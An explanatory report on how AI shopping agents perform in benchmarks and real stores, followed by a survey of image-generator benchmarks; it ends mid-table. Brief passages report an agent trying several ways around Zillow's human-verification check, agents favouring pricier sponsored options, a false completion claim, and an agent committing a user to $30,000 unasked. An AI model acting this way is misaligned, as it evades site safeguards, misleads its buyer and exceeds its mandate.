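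Zhang and colleagues' example of a false claim of completion, a DoorDash order, is doubtful. The task was to order a Big Mac and 20 McNuggets. Sonnet 4.6 put both in the cart and accurately wrote that both items were correct, but the run ended before it placed a valid order. The judge also faulted it for choosing a 20-piece box instead of two boxes of 10, although the task asked for 20 pieces.

Blocked access is the hardest of these problems to solve with a better model, because the website's owner decides whether to admit agents. Agents are easy to detect. In *ClawBench*, their keystrokes came 3 to 16 milliseconds apart, compared with 191 to 271 for people, and they clicked without moving the mouse. When Zillow required GLM-5 to press and hold a button to prove it was human, the agent recognised the bot check, tried several ways around it, then moved to another rental site without submitting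 an application. Sonnet 4.6 identified a similar check on PayPal but could not pass it either. *OSWorld 2.0* avoids such checks by using its own websites, so a higher score there would not show that an agent can get into a real shop's website.

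## Shopping agents in purchase tests and in use

Maia Bittner, the chief product officer of the fintech company Imprint, asked Muse, Meta's AI agent, to buy windscreen wipers from AutoZone. About 17 hours later, Muse told her that AutoZone had cancelled the order because of an unspecified error, and suggested she order the wipers from Amazon herself. The German trade site etailment recounts this from a CNBC report.

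Muse may have entered a wrong detail, AutoZone's website may have mishandled a correct order, or AutoZone may have rejected the order because a program placed it. Only the first would be the AI model's mistake, and the story does not show which one happened. To measure the model's mistakes, researchers need a shop that always works and never blocks agents.

### Visa's shopping test

On 5 November 2026, the payments company Visa published results from a test that does not use real shops' checkouts. The test covered 22 models from 12 laboratories. Each model made three attempts at each of 15 shopping tasks, such as buying a TV, a laptop or a personal care appliance.

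The customer does not state all her needs at the start. In the TV task, she mentions that a relative recommended a brand and that she holds a membership with a supplier. The agent has to ask about her budget, the video formats she needs and what she wants for gaming. It should then choose a suitable TV, or buy nothing if none fits. It passes only if it uncovers every requirement and makes the right decision.

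The models passed 57.2% of runs overall. The best passed 37 of 45 runs (82.2%), and the worst passed 13 (28.9%). Roberts (2026) reports in *AI agents went shopping for TVs and laptops* that Gemini and Muse agents scored highest.

A model passed all three attempts at a task 34.2% of the time, well above the 19% expected if every run had the same chance of passing. But a single success was weak evidence of reliability, because a model that passed one attempt passed both of the others about 60% of the time (34.2/57.2).

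Visa found that 54% of failed runs ended in a purchase, either of an unsuitable product or before the agent had uncovered all the customer's requirements. An agent that bought the right TV without asking about gaming would be in that group. Many news reports overstate this result. NDTV Profit's *Black Friday’s AI Paradox?*, for example, reports that in more than half of the failed runs the agent bought a product that did not match the customer's stated requirements. Failed runs that ended in a purchase make up 23% of all runs, so agents bought the wrong product in at most 23% of runs, and probably fewer.

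The five models that uncovered the most requirements passed 70.2% of runs, compared with 44.4% for the five that uncovered the fewest. Part of this gap is built into the test, because an agent must uncover every requirement to pass. The five models that cost the most per run also did somewhat better, passing 67.1% of runs compared with 50.2% for the five cheapest.

Visa has a commercial interest in these results. It sells payment services for AI agents and says it has worked with more than 100 companies, including Amazon and Meta, to connect agents to those services. Visa gains if businesses conclude that agents need better safeguards, but not if they give up on agents. In its announcement, Visa says the results do not mean agents are unready for commerce. It also lets the public watch replays of the runs, so outsiders can check some of the grading.

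In *EComAgentBench* (2026), which also uses hidden requirements, an agent succeeds if it finds the exact target product or if a language model judges that another product meets every requirement. The paper reports two checks of this judge. In the first, the judge wrongly faulted an exact match at most once for any of the seven models tested. The second looked at GPT-5.4's 17 successes with products other than the target, and all 17 products did meet the requirements. Neither check directly examined alternatives that the judge rejected, so some valid choices may still have counted as failures.

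### Missing items and unwanted ones

A single success rate doesn't distinguish agents that fail to find what the customer wants from agents that buy too much. *Evaluating Open-Weight E-Commerce Agents with Environment-Grounded Verification* (2026) separates these failures by comparing the agent's final cart with the correct one. Recall is the share of wanted items that are in the cart, and precision is the share of items in the cart that the customer wanted.

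Qwen3.5-35B had the highest recall in the study, 0.85, and achieved the customer's goal most often, 66% of the time. Its precision was 0.89, lower than that of five agents that achieved the goal less often. It was better than those agents at finding products but worse at leaving out unwanted ones. A shopper who reviews the cart before paying can easily delete an extra item, but has to return it if the agent has already paid. Agents in Sierra's banking test made a similar mistake, taking the right actions and then adding others.

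### How agents choose between similar products

Visa's tasks have a right answer, but people often give an agent vaguer requests. Someone who asks for "a good fitness watch" leaves the choice almost entirely to the model. Allouah, Besbes and colleagues (2025) studied such choices in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* using ACES, a simulated shop that shows eight products in two rows of four, with all the information on one page. The agent sees a screenshot and puts one product in the cart.

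The researchers used eight kinds of product, from toothpaste to washing machines, and generated 500 versions of the page for each. They randomly varied the products' positions, prices, ratings, numbers of reviews and labels such as "Sponsored" and "Overall Pick", so a consistent difference in what the agent bought must come from these features and not from the products.

They then fitted a conditional logit model, a standard way to analyse choices. Each product j gets a score U_j, which adds up the effects of its row, column, labels, price, rating, number of reviews and identity. The chance that the agent picks it is

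P(j) = e^(U_j) / Σ e^(U_k)

where the sum runs over all eight products. For GPT-4.1, a place in the top row adds 1.045 to the score, and a place in the first column adds 1.122. A product in the top left corner is therefore e^2.167, or about 8.7, times as likely to be chosen as an identical one in the bottom right. If all eight products were identical, the estimates of Allouah and colleagues would give the following shares. An agent with no preference for any position would choose each one 12.5% of the time.

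| Model | Top row in total | Most chosen position | Least chosen position |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 77% | Top row, second column: 27% | Bottom row, first column: 3% |
| GPT-4.1 | 74% | Top row, first column: 37% | Bottom row, third column: 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 59% | Top row, third column: 20% | Bottom row, second column: 6% |

A preference for the top row doesn't hurt the buyer if the products are equally good. To find real mistakes, the researchers made sets of products that were identical except that one was cheaper or had a higher rating. When one product was rated 0.1 stars higher, GPT-4o picked a different one 71.7% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 28.7% and GPT-4.1 about 15%. Gemini 2.0 Flash never did. When one product was slightly cheaper, GPT-4.1 picked a more expensive one about 9% of the time. Errors became less common as the differences grew.

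The same models made almost no mistakes when they were explicitly told to stay within a budget or to buy a certain colour or brand. Together with Visa's results, this suggests that models choose well when they know what matters to the buyer, and that much of the difficulty is in finding that out. However, ACES is much simpler than a real shop, and all the models tested date from 2025 or earlier.

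Telling an agent to ignore position made no significant difference to the position effects. The effects also remained when the agent received a plain list of product data with no images, so they do not come from how it reads a web page. When Google replaced a preview of Gemini 2.5 Flash with the official release, the model's preference switched from the bottom row to the top.

Sellers can exploit such preferences. In ACES, a second AI model rewrote a product's description after seeing competitors' sales data. One round of rewriting significantly raised the product's market share in a quarter of the experiments, and the average gain was 2.5 to 6 percentage points, depending on the shopping agent.

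An agent's treatment of advertisements may depend on whose instructions it follows. The ACES agents, which worked only for the buyer, were less likely to buy a product labelled "Sponsored". Shopifreaks' *AI shopping agents tend to push pricier sponsored options* (2026) summarises a study by researchers at Princeton and the University of Washington of agents whose platform had an interest in the sponsored option. In that study, 15 of 23 models favoured a more expensive sponsored flight in over half of cases.

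*If I Had to Buy Just ONE* (2026), an audit of commercial advice from ChatGPT, Gemini and Google's AI Overviews, found that the recommended products varied between systems and between repeated observations. ChatGPT expressed a first-person preference in 79% of the responses that recommended products, compared with 7% for Gemini and 2% for AI Overviews, but such a preference does not mean it will recommend the same product again.

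### When agents trade with one another

In the tests so far, the seller's side is fixed, but Microsoft's 2025 experiment, Magentic Marketplace, put agents on both sides. It simulated 300 businesses in trades such as food delivery and home improvement, and 100 customers, each with a list of items and amenities they wanted. According to PaymentsJournal's *Agentic AI Is Still Prone to Human-Type Mistakes*, the agents did better than simple methods such as choosing at random, but other parties could manipulate them, and they struggled when they had too many options. Developers have since replaced the models tested.

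In Anthropic's Project Deal, agents represented 69 of the company's employees in an internal marketplace, with a budget of $100 each. The agents agreed 186 deals from more than 500 listed items, including snowboards, keyboards and lamps. Realtid's *AI börjar shoppa loss*, which relays an account by Futurism, reports that participants rated their deals 4 out of 7 on average. One employee ended up with a snowboard identical to one they already owned.

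Agents can complete trades when everyone has agreed to deal with them. The average rating is harder to interpret, because nobody knows how the employees would have rated deals they had made themselves. A low rating might also reflect what colleagues were selling more than how well the agents bargained.

### The end of Instant Checkout

OpenAI launched Instant Checkout in September 2025 to let people buy products without leaving ChatGPT. In March 2026 it confirmed that it was ending the service in favour of retailers' own apps inside ChatGPT (Juodis, 2026, *Agentic Commerce*). Walmart had reported that its conversion rate, the share of shoppers who go on to buy, was three times lower for products sold directly in the chat than for those that linked to its website. The Daily Upside's *The Bots Are Ready to Shop But Are the Humans?* suggests that disappointing sales at Walmart may have influenced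 OpenAI's decision.

A shopper who sees the right product in a chat may still prefer to pay on a familiar site, where she can read reviews or add other things to her order. A low conversion rate therefore doesn't measure how often an agent makes errors. The end of Instant Checkout is evidence of what shoppers and retailers wanted from that service, but weak evidence of how often ChatGPT chose the wrong product.

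OpenAI has not given up on shopping. It has since launched agents called Dots, which can also make purchases.

### Commerce protocols

Instant Checkout came with the Agentic Commerce Protocol (ACP), a shared format that OpenAI developed with the payments company Stripe. It covers the cart, the order, the checkout and a payment token that the buyer delegates to the agent. In January 2026, Google announced a rival, the Universal Commerce Protocol (UCP), which also covers finding products and handling orders after purchase. The Model Context Protocol (MCP), which developers often mention alongside these two, is a general way to connect agents to tools and data and has no features specific to shopping.

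A commerce protocol lets an agent send an order in named fields, much like the function calls in simulated customer service, instead of clicking through a website. This should prevent some mistakes with menus and forms, but it will not help an agent that has misunderstood what the buyer wants. Position effects may also remain, since they appeared in ACES even when agents received structured product data.

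A protocol is also useful only if an agent can find a shop that supports it. Juodis looked for the kind of machine-readable file that UCP uses on the websites of ten companies that had announced support for UCP or ACP. Nine of the sites responded, and none had such a file at any of the addresses he tried. But UCP does not specify an address for the file, and Google's own checkout already works with retailers such as Nike and Wayfair. Companies may therefore support a protocol for chosen partners in a way that other agents cannot detect.

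Without a protocol, the agent has to read the shop's ordinary pages. Juodis tried to read product pages from ten US retailers with four kinds of software. A program that openly identified itself as an agent could read pages from two of the retailers. The best-disguised program, which matched an ordinary browser in every detail he could control, could read pages from five. Juodis's employer, Decodo, sells tools for collecting data from websites, so it benefits from publicising such obstacles.

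Some of these failures gave no error message. One retailer's server reported success but returned a human-verification page. Another retailer listed the same product at 8,196 Indian rupees and 81.99 US dollars at the same time. An agent that read the first number as dollars would wrongly reject the product as too expensive, though the shop would have caused part of the confusion.

### Retailers that admit or block agents

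Even an agent that works perfectly cannot buy from a shop that refuses it. By late November 2026, retailers had adopted very different policies:

| Retailer | Access for outside shopping agents |
|---|---|
| QVC | Lets agents complete purchases |
| Walmart, Sephora | Admit selected agents |
| Gap, Coach | Allow browsing but not checkout |
| Target | Sometimes blocks agents by accident |
| eBay, United Airlines, Kohl's | Restrict or block agents |
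| Amazon | Blocks outside agents |

The QVC entry comes from PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door*, and the other entries come from NDTV Profit and etailment. A shop's policy can also depend on how the customer reaches it. A customer can pick a Walmart product inside Google's Gemini, but Walmart's own assistant, Sparky, then takes over the basket.

Amazon blocked Muse in September 2026 and had earlier stopped Elon Musk's Grok from placing orders. It is also suing the AI company Perplexity, alleging that the company's Comet browser hides automated shopping. Perplexity argues that its users have authorised the agent to act for them. In August a federal appeals court vacated a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, but the case continues, according to Engadget's *Why some websites are blocking AI agents from accessing the web*.

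Amazon says it is protecting customers' security and data. It also has a commercial motive, because agents that shop for customers make paid placement in search results less valuable. The Daily Upside puts Amazon's expected advertising revenue for the year at nearly $84 billion, much of it from sellers who pay for higher placement. Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, has said the company could work with outside agents on suitable commercial terms.

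Users can't tell accidental blocks from deliberate ones. Muse has run into human-verification checks at Walmart, a Meta partner that says it did not mean to stop the agent. Zillow has acknowledged that its defences against data collection sometimes block agents it permits. A reliable way for sites to recognise approved agents could prevent these problems. Amazon's block, however, is a business decision that a more accurate model would not change.

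Default settings also affect access. Cloudflare, which many websites use to filter traffic, now distinguishes between search engines, programs that collect training data, and agents that act for a user. Since 15 September, it has blocked the last two by default from pages with advertisements on new domains. A website's owner can change this setting, but a small shop may be blocking agents without having decided to.

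### A test with real money

The advertising company Dentsu tested shopping agents around Black Friday. It gave Muse and OpenAI's Dot a credit card and told each to make 12 purchases of toys, running gear and kitchen appliances from Walmart, Target, Best Buy and Amazon. Dentsu capped prices at $80 for toys and $150 for shoes and appliances. The agents placed 22 orders totaling $1,845.64, according to Marketing Brew's *What happened when an agency gave AI agents access*.

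All three kinds of obstacle appeared. The agents compared few brands. In eight of the ten cases where Dentsu had not specified a brand, Muse considered only one brand, and Dot considered fewer than two on average. Muse also waited for Black Friday and paid $14.32 more than it would have in the middle of the week. The bank flagged four payments as possible fraud, and Dentsu had to clear them by hand. One retailer blocked all 158 of the agents' requests for its pages, and another allowed three of nearly 150.

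Those 158 blocked requests can't be counted as 158 failed purchases, because an agent may request dozens of pages while shopping for one item and could also buy it elsewhere. Dentsu, using Claude as the judge, gave Dot a B+ and Muse a B−, but the grades are based on 22 orders, which is weak evidence of how either agent would do in general.

### Who pays for a wrong purchase

When an agent charges the wrong amount in a real shop, rather than in simulated customer service, someone has to bear the loss. Realtid's *AI-agenter som shoppar blir vanligare* reports that Best Buy's terms treat a purchase by a digital agent as the customer's own. Some other retailers have added clauses disclaiming responsibility for faulty AI purchases.

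Payment companies have begun to cover part of the risk. American Express says it will protect eligible customers from charges caused by an AI agent's error when they buy through specified agents. Stripe protects certain purchases made with its Link wallet. But JPMorgan Chase's finance chief, Jeremy Barnum, warned that customers who give an agent their bank login could be responsible for what it does, and the bank blocks such access where it can.

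It can be hard to tell whether the agent made an error. New protocols record what the buyer authorised, but *Get In, Decide, Prove* (2026) points out that a dispute may also depend on what the shop showed the agent and what the agent accepted. If the shop never published its delivery time or return policy in a form the agent could read, it may be impossible to establish later whether the purchase met the buyer's conditions.

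It can be hard to assign blame when an agent makes a bad purchase. In the best-known case, Sebastian Heyneman, who runs a start-up in San Francisco, told an agent to get him a speaking opportunity at the World Economic Forum in Davos. The agent secured a place for $30,000, which he could not afford. Andrew Lee, the founder of Tasklet, which makes the agent, told CBS News that such problems can arise when a user's instructions conflict. CBS News' *AI "agents" can do your shopping. Should you let them?* also quotes him as saying that his company does not recommend agents for shopping yet. Whatever Heyneman's instructions were, the agent could probably have prevented the problem by asking him about the price before committing him.

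Wrong purchases can also hurt shops. Amazon's Buy for Me tool places orders on other retailers' websites for Amazon's customers. Hitchcock Paper, a stationery shop in Virginia, learned it was included when it received orders for a stress ball it had never sold, according to Bizcommunity's *Online retailers push back against Amazon's Shop Direct*. The mistake therefore probably began in Amazon's catalogue, not with the agent that placed the order.

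### Why there is no failure rate for agents in use

To calculate how often deployed agents fail, someone would need to know how every purchase delegated to them ended. Mishaps like Heyneman's don't provide that information, because they reach the news for being unusual or expensive. Nobody reports the thousands of ordinary orders that may have gone well, or the small mistakes that buyers never noticed.

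The consultancy Bain estimates that agents handle about 0.4% of online transactions worldwide. That figure includes wrong purchases that went through and excludes attempts that websites blocked, so it does not measure how reliably agents complete purchases. It is also low partly because few people delegate purchases. In a survey reported in PYMNTS's *Retailers See AI Shoppers but Still Can’t Connect Visits to Sales*, more than half of consumers would let an agent search and compare products, but only 6% would let it buy something on its own. None of the merchants in that study could fully connect visits from AI systems to completed purchases.

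Wahba (2026), in *Black Friday will put AI shopping agents to the test*, reports that 54% of adults have used AI for at least one shopping task but only 23% trust it to handle transactions. The trust figure does not measure accuracy either, because people might distrust an accurate agent or trust one whose mistakes they did not see.

Controlled tests are therefore the best evidence of model error. Visa's runs ended before checkout, ACES gave every model the same working shop, and the cart tests compared each order with a known answer. *Agentic Commerce World* (2026) tests ten models from 2026 with simulated trading partners that always respond the same way to the same action. *Get In, Decide, Prove* instead varies the merchant while keeping the agent's task fixed, which shows how much the shop affects the results. Tests on live websites, such as ClawBench, do not separate model error from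 other causes of failure unless someone examines each failure.

News reports sometimes mix them as well. etailment cites Visa's 43% failure rate straight after describing agents that get stuck at logins, human-verification checks and complicated checkouts. Visa's test included none of these obstacles, so they could not have caused its failures. An agent in use faces both sets of problems. Suppose it chooses the right product 82% of the time, like the best models in Visa's test, and can complete a purchase at half of the shops. If the two are unrelated, it buys the right product 41% of the time. Even if it always chose correctly, that would rise only to 50%.

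## How fast image generators have improved, by each way of measuring

An image generator can finish a picture without going through a shop or bank, so a low score on an image test comes from either the generator or the grading. Scores depend heavily on the choice of prompts and grader. In 2026, Google's Nano Banana Pro scored 84.8 out of 100 on one set of difficult prompts and 23.9% on another. Whether image generators improve quickly therefore depends on the kind of test.

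### Object checkers

*GenEval* (Ghosh, Hajishirzi and Schmidt, 2023) showed that software could grade pictures made from simple requests about as well as people can. Its test has 553 short prompts, each naming one or two everyday objects. Some also specify a colour, a position, or a number from two to four. A typical prompt might describe a dog to the left of a bench.

The grader relies on an object detector, a program trained on photographs to outline each object it recognises and give a confidence level:

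- For presence, it checks that the detector found every kind of object in the prompt.
- For count, it compares the number of outlined objects with the number requested. It counts only objects with at least 90% confidence, because the detector tends to outline too many.
- For position, it compares the centres of the two objects, which must be a minimum distance apart.
- For colour, it cuts out the object, replaces the background with grey, and has a second model, CLIP, pick the colour name that fits best.

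The requests are easy, but the scoring is strict because a picture passes only if everything in the prompt is right. The best model in 2023, IF-XL, scored 61%. No model got more than 15% of the position prompts right, or more than 35% of the prompts that gave two objects different colours. The grader's verdicts matched people's on 83% of pictures, while two people agreed with each other on 88%.

By July 2026 the best scores had reached about 90%. *Boogu-Image-0.1* (2026), which introduces an open image model, lists HiDream-O1-Image at 0.90. The failure rate on this measure fell from 39% to 10% in three years.

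### Benchmark drift

The true improvement was probably larger. *GenEval 2* (Kamath, Chang and colleagues, 2025) compared the automatic scores with human judgments of pictures that eight models made from the original GenEval prompts. The table shows five of the models.

| Model | Automatic score | Human score |
|---|---|---|
| Stable Diffusion 2.1 | 44.8% | 42.5% |
| Stable Diffusion XL | 53.5% | 56.6% |
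| Flux.1-dev | 62.9% | 73.1% |
| Qwen-Image | 81.4% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Image (Nano Banana) | 75.4% | 93.1% |

The automatic grader was accurate for models released before it but increasingly underrated later ones. Kamath and colleagues use the term benchmark drift for this effect, which occurs because newer models draw different pictures while the grader stays the same. For example, the grader's detector was trained on photographs that usually show dining tables from above, surrounded by chairs or people. It recognised a table drawn by Stable Diffusion 2.1 but labelled one drawn by Bagel, a 2025 model, as a bench.

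Between Stable Diffusion 2.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash Image, the automatic score rose by 31 points and the human score by 51, so drift hid about 20 points of progress. Drift also changed how the models ranked, since the automatic grader put Gemini below Qwen-Image while people put it slightly ahead. A model that scores 90% with this grader may therefore draw better than one that scores 75%, or its objects may only look more like the detector's training photographs.

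People passed at least 94.8% of the pictures from each of the four newest models when a language model had expanded the prompts into fuller descriptions. One of these models, Flux.1-dev, came out in August 2024, so GenEval had been nearly saturated for over a year when Kamath and colleagues published their results.

Older tests can also rank current models misleadingly. *Boogu-Image-0.1* reports a score of 86.0 for OpenAI's GPT-Image-2 on DPG-Bench, a test that uses long prompts, and 88.3 for the older open model Qwen-Image. According to the paper, scores on both DPG-Bench and GenEval differ substantially from human preferences.

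### More requirements in each prompt

Kamath and colleagues wrote 800 prompts to replace the saturated test. Each prompt has three to ten elements, which can be objects, attributes, numbers or relations. One of the longest describes seven purple flamingos playing with a green sheep behind five metal croissants. People then checked each element separately.

The best model, Qwen-Image with expanded prompts, got 85.3% of elements right but only 35.8% of whole prompts. The formula p^n, which describes how errors compound over an agent's steps, predicts almost the same gap. If each element independently has an 85.3% chance of being right, the chance of getting a whole prompt right is 38%, averaged over lengths from three to ten elements.

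The formula fits the average better than it fits the longest prompts. It gives 20% for prompts with ten elements, but the leading models scored close to zero at the highest levels of complexity. Numbers, positions and actions such as chasing are harder than other elements, and longer prompts leave more room for them. Qwen-Image drew the right objects 99% of the time but put them in the right relative positions only 60% of the time.

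The new test also has an automatic grader, Soft-TIFA. A vision-language model, which can answer questions about pictures, gives the probability p_i that each element is right. The score for a prompt with N elements is the geometric mean of these probabilities:

score = (p_1 × p_2 × … × p_N)^(1/N)

Soft-TIFA is more lenient than pass-or-fail grading, so its score is not the share of prompts a model gets right. A picture with nine elements at 99% and one at 5% scores 73%, though a person would fail it. Soft-TIFA gave Gemini 2.5 Flash Image 44.6%, while people passed 31.0% of its pictures.

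Some low scores on newer tests reflect real failures by the generators rather than faulty graders. *NegT2IBench* (2026) tests generators on prompts that specify what a picture should leave out or what should not be true of it. People accepted only 34.3% of 600 pictures, and the benchmark's own grader accepted slightly more, 36.8%.

### Preference arenas

A preference arena doesn't check whether a picture is correct. Visitors see two pictures made from the same prompt by different models, and vote for the one they prefer. Many arenas turn the votes into an Elo rating, a system first used for chess players. If models A and B have ratings R_A and R_B, the predicted chance that a voter prefers A is

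P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

The arena calculates the ratings that best fit all the votes. A model that wins 64% of its votes against another is rated about 100 points higher, and one that wins 76% is rated about 200 points higher.

The rating scale has no fixed zero and no ceiling. Only differences between ratings matter, so adding 500 points to every model's rating would leave every prediction the same. If each new model wins 64% of votes against the previous best, the top rating rises by 100 points each time, whether errors appear in half of the pictures or in one in a thousand.

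Ratings can also hide progress. If two models both make attractive pictures from easy prompts, voters will choose by taste and the ratings will be close, even if one model is much better at drawing exactly 23 objects. Ratings also depend on which prompts visitors enter. Sani, Ku and colleagues (2026) criticise an earlier arena, GenAI-Arena, in *ImagenWorld* for having prompts that favour certain topics.

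Arena ratings contain some information about accuracy. *GenOlympiad* (Hu, Bell and Zheng, 2026) found that models with higher ratings in three arenas generally also did better on its own test of strict requirements. Nano Banana Pro was an exception, with the highest score of any image generator on that test but only middling arena ratings. An arena can show that people prefer a new model to an old one, but it doesn't measure how closely either one follows the user's request.

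### Tests built from real use

Other researchers collect real requests from users. Ge, Luo and colleagues (2025), in *Constantly Improving Image Models Need Constantly Improving Benchmarks*, gathered more than 31,000 prompts from social media posts about the image generator OpenAI added to ChatGPT in March 2025. People asked, for example, for product labels in another language or receipts with a particular total. They built a benchmark called ECHO from these prompts, with 848 for new pictures and 710 for changes to existing ones.

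Such requests rarely have one right answer, so ECHO uses a win rate. Three vision-language models score each picture, and a majority decides the winner of each pair. OpenAI's generator won most often, followed by Nano Banana. On the editing tasks, the relative lead of OpenAI's generator over the open model Bagel was 3.2 times as large as on GEdit, an earlier editing test. This suggests that GEdit's simple requests had made the two models look more alike than they were.

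The size of that lead is uncertain because the automatic judges agreed poorly with people. On 200 sets of pictures that five experts had ranked, the best judge's rank correlation with the experts was 0.117. Ignoring ties, it ordered about 56% of pairs as the experts did, compared with 50% for guessing. The prompts may also favour OpenAI's model, because people wrote them with that model in mind and, as Ge and colleagues acknowledge, are more likely to post successes than failures.

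In the posts, users in 2025 still complained that faces changed when they edited photographs and that pictures came out with a yellow tint. Ge and colleagues measured both problems and confirmed them. But an automatic judge rated the model's lettering nearly perfect, although garbled text had been one of the best-known faults of earlier generators.

ImagenWorld relies more heavily on people. Sani and colleagues had three raters score each picture on how well it followed the instructions, how attractive and coherent it was, and whether it had visible flaws. They tested 14 models released up to 2025 on 3,600 tasks, divided equally between six kinds of job and six kinds of subject.

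The models did well on art and photorealistic scenes but poorly on screenshots and information graphics. They were also worse at editing than at making new pictures, especially when only a small part had to change. Some drew a new image, and others returned the original unchanged. A user who wants to correct only the date on a poster could find that other parts of it have changed too.

A more recent test suggests that image generators have become better at working with existing pictures. *MDMR-Bench* (2026) requires a model to combine several reference pictures into a new one. GPT-5.4, acting as the judge, gave OpenAI's GPT-Image-1.5 a score of 75.2 and GPT-Image-2 a score of 86.4. These are overall scores, so they do not mean that 86% of the pictures were free of errors.

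ECHO and ImagenWorld each compare models at one point in time, so they show generators' strengths and weaknesses better than their rate of improvement. They support a claim of great progress by 2025 in photographs, art and short text, but not in editing or dense, text-heavy graphics.

### Exam diagrams

The fastest measured improvement on a strict test is on exam questions that ask for a drawing. *GenExam* (Wang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,000 prompts in ten subjects, including chemistry, geography and music. A prompt might ask for the structure of a molecule, and a typical grading question is whether the molecule has exactly eight carbon atoms. GPT-5 grades each picture by answering about seven such questions, with a correct drawing for reference, and by rating spelling, logical consistency and readability.

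A picture passes the strict score only if every answer is right and all three ratings are at the maximum. The partial score gives 70% of its weight to the questions and 10% to each rating.

OpenAI's GPT-Image-1, from 2025, had a strict score of 13.1%. GPT-Image-1.5, released later that year, scored 42.5%. According to Hu and colleagues, GPT-Image-2 scored 74.6% in 2026. The share of completely correct diagrams rose more than fivefold in little more than a year.

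The partial score rose much less steeply, from 62.2% for GPT-Image-1 to 81.5% for GPT-Image-1.5. GPT-Image-1 already got most of each diagram right, but nearly every diagram had at least one mistake, so its strict score was low. As those remaining mistakes became rarer, the strict score rose steeply. Looking only at partial scores would miss most of the increase in how many diagrams a teacher could use without correcting them.

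### GenOlympiad

Hu and colleagues created GenOlympiad, a benchmark published in October 2026, to find requests that the best models still cannot handle. It has 801 prompts in nine areas. One asks for 23 dice that add up to 131, and another for a compass on a boat with its needle pointing toward the setting sun. The researchers made each prompt hard by including at least one requirement that is difficult to meet but possible to check, rather than by adding more and more objects or conditions.

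Claude Opus 5, following the researchers' instructions, wrote a separate grading program for each prompt. The grading has several stages:

1. A vision-language model answers easy questions, such as whether the picture contains many dice with their top faces visible. A single "no" gives the picture zero.
2. For most of the hard questions, the software marks the evidence on the picture. It draws a box around each die, for example, or extends the line of the compass needle.
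3. The vision-language model checks that the marks are in the right place, and the software tries again if they are not.
4. An ordinary program does the rest, counting the boxes and adding up the numbers.

Marking the evidence made the grading much more accurate. On 117 hard questions that needed marking, a model agreed with people 68.4% of the time when it just looked at the picture and 91.5% of the time when it worked from the marks. Over all 365 questions that people checked, agreement was 95.3%.

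Even a small grading error rate matters when scores are this low. If a generator met the requirements in 10% of pictures, and the grader misjudged 5% of the pictures that met them and 5% of those that didn't, the reported score would be 14%.

Hu and colleagues leave an item out of a model's score if the software cannot place the marks correctly, perhaps because the dice overlap or are too small. This avoids a guess, but models are then not all graded on the same prompts. Weaker generators had many more items left out. A weak model that passed 30 of 600 graded prompts, with another 201 left out, would score 5.0%, but only 3.7% if all the pictures left out were counted as failures. The benchmark therefore probably understates the gap between weak and strong models, although some of those pictures may have been correct.

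The table compares five models on the two strict tests. A dash means the sources give no figure.

| Model | GenExam strict | GenExam partial | GenOlympiad strict | GenOlympiad partial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-Image-1 | 13.1% | 62.2% | 5.2% | 14.9% |
| GPT-Image-1.5 | 42.5% | 81.5% | 6.0% | 15.8% |
| GPT-Image-2 | 74.6% | – | 10.2% | 23.4% |
| GPT-Image-2.5 | – | – | 14.9% | 29.6% |
| Nano Banana Pro | 70.2% | 93.0% | 23.9% | 40.0% |

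From GPT-Image-1 to GPT-Image-2, OpenAI's strict score rose 61.5 points on GenExam but only 5 on GenOlympiad. One GenOlympiad increase, from 5.2% to 6.0%, amounts to about six prompts, which is too few to count as progress, even though the score on GenExam's diagrams tripled over the same step. Later GenOlympiad increases were larger, and GPT-Image-2.5 passes nearly three times as many of its prompts as GPT-Image-1 did.

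OpenAI's models also improved unevenly across the nine areas. Between GPT-Image-1 and GPT-Image-2.5, strict scores rose from 11.4% to 30.4% for text and from 1.3% to 18.4% for spatial reasoning. They rose only from 3.9% to 6.8% for knowledge of the world, such as national flags and time differences between countries.

Newer image generators have not always scored higher on the study's prompts. Nano Banana Pro, which Google released in November 2025, has the best score of any image generator in the study. GPT-Image-2.5 scored lower, as did Google's Nano Banana 2, which came out in 2026 and scored 12.4%. Nano Banana 2 is part of Google's faster Flash line, so it is not a direct successor to Nano Banana Pro.

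Hu and colleagues chose difficult prompts for GenOlympiad, so Nano Banana Pro's strict score of 23.9% does not mean that it fails three quarters of everyday requests. *Benchmarking Frontier Text-to-Image Models on the Image Description Prompts* (Abdoli, Al-Sumaidaee and Rashad, 2026) reports a test by the company Perle in which four models received the 48 most complex descriptions from a collection of about 7,000 photographs. Nano Banana Pro scored 84.8 out of 100 and a version of FLUX.2 scored 82.3. On GenOlympiad's strict score, FLUX.2 pro has 6.3%, about a quarter of Nano Banana Pro's.

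The Perle score gives partial credit, which helps explain why the two models look so close. It is also somewhat noisy. The judge gave FLUX.2's picture of a car-shaped mailbox full credit for a sign that read exactly "1118 PRINTERY RD.", but also deducted points for garbled or illegible letters in the address. Without that deduction, the picture would have scored 61 instead of 50.

### What produced the gains

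Precise requests are difficult for image generators because, as Abdoli and colleagues point out, the main designs do not explicitly represent a constraint such as "exactly four objects". They learn a smooth relationship between descriptions and pictures, which suits lighting and colour better than numbers and spelling. Developers have tried to address this through changes to areas including the training data, the model's design, and the planning before it draws.

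A model learns to draw three cups more easily if its training captions say how many cups are in each picture. OpenAI's 2023 paper on DALL-E 3, which Kamath and colleagues cite, is titled *Improving image generation with better captions*. The training pictures matter too. Qwen-Image beat the other models in ImagenWorld on text-heavy graphics such as posters, and Sani and colleagues point to its developers' use of artificial training images full of text. That explanation is plausible, but Sani and colleagues did not test it by training a version of the model without those images.

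Model design has also changed. Many newer systems combine a language model with an image generator, so the part that interprets the request is much better at language. It is hard to tell from outside how much this contributed to the leading commercial models. Sani and colleagues list the architectures of GPT-Image-1 and Gemini 2.0 Flash as unknown.

The evidence about planning is better because researchers can add a planning step to an existing generator and measure the change. Kamath and colleagues used GPT-4o to expand the GenEval 2 prompts before giving them to the image models. Flux.1-dev's share of correct pictures rose from 15.3% to 29.5%, while Gemini 2.5 Flash Image's rose only from 31.0% to 32.3%.

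Hu and colleagues did the same with GPT-Image-2.5, using two language models to rewrite the prompts. They also had GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI's leading language model, write a program that drew the picture on a web page. The table gives strict scores overall and in four of the nine areas. "Hidden calculation" covers prompts that require the system to work out an answer, such as what values on 23 dice add up to 131.

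| System | Overall | Hidden calculation | Text | Quantity and precision | Spatial reasoning |
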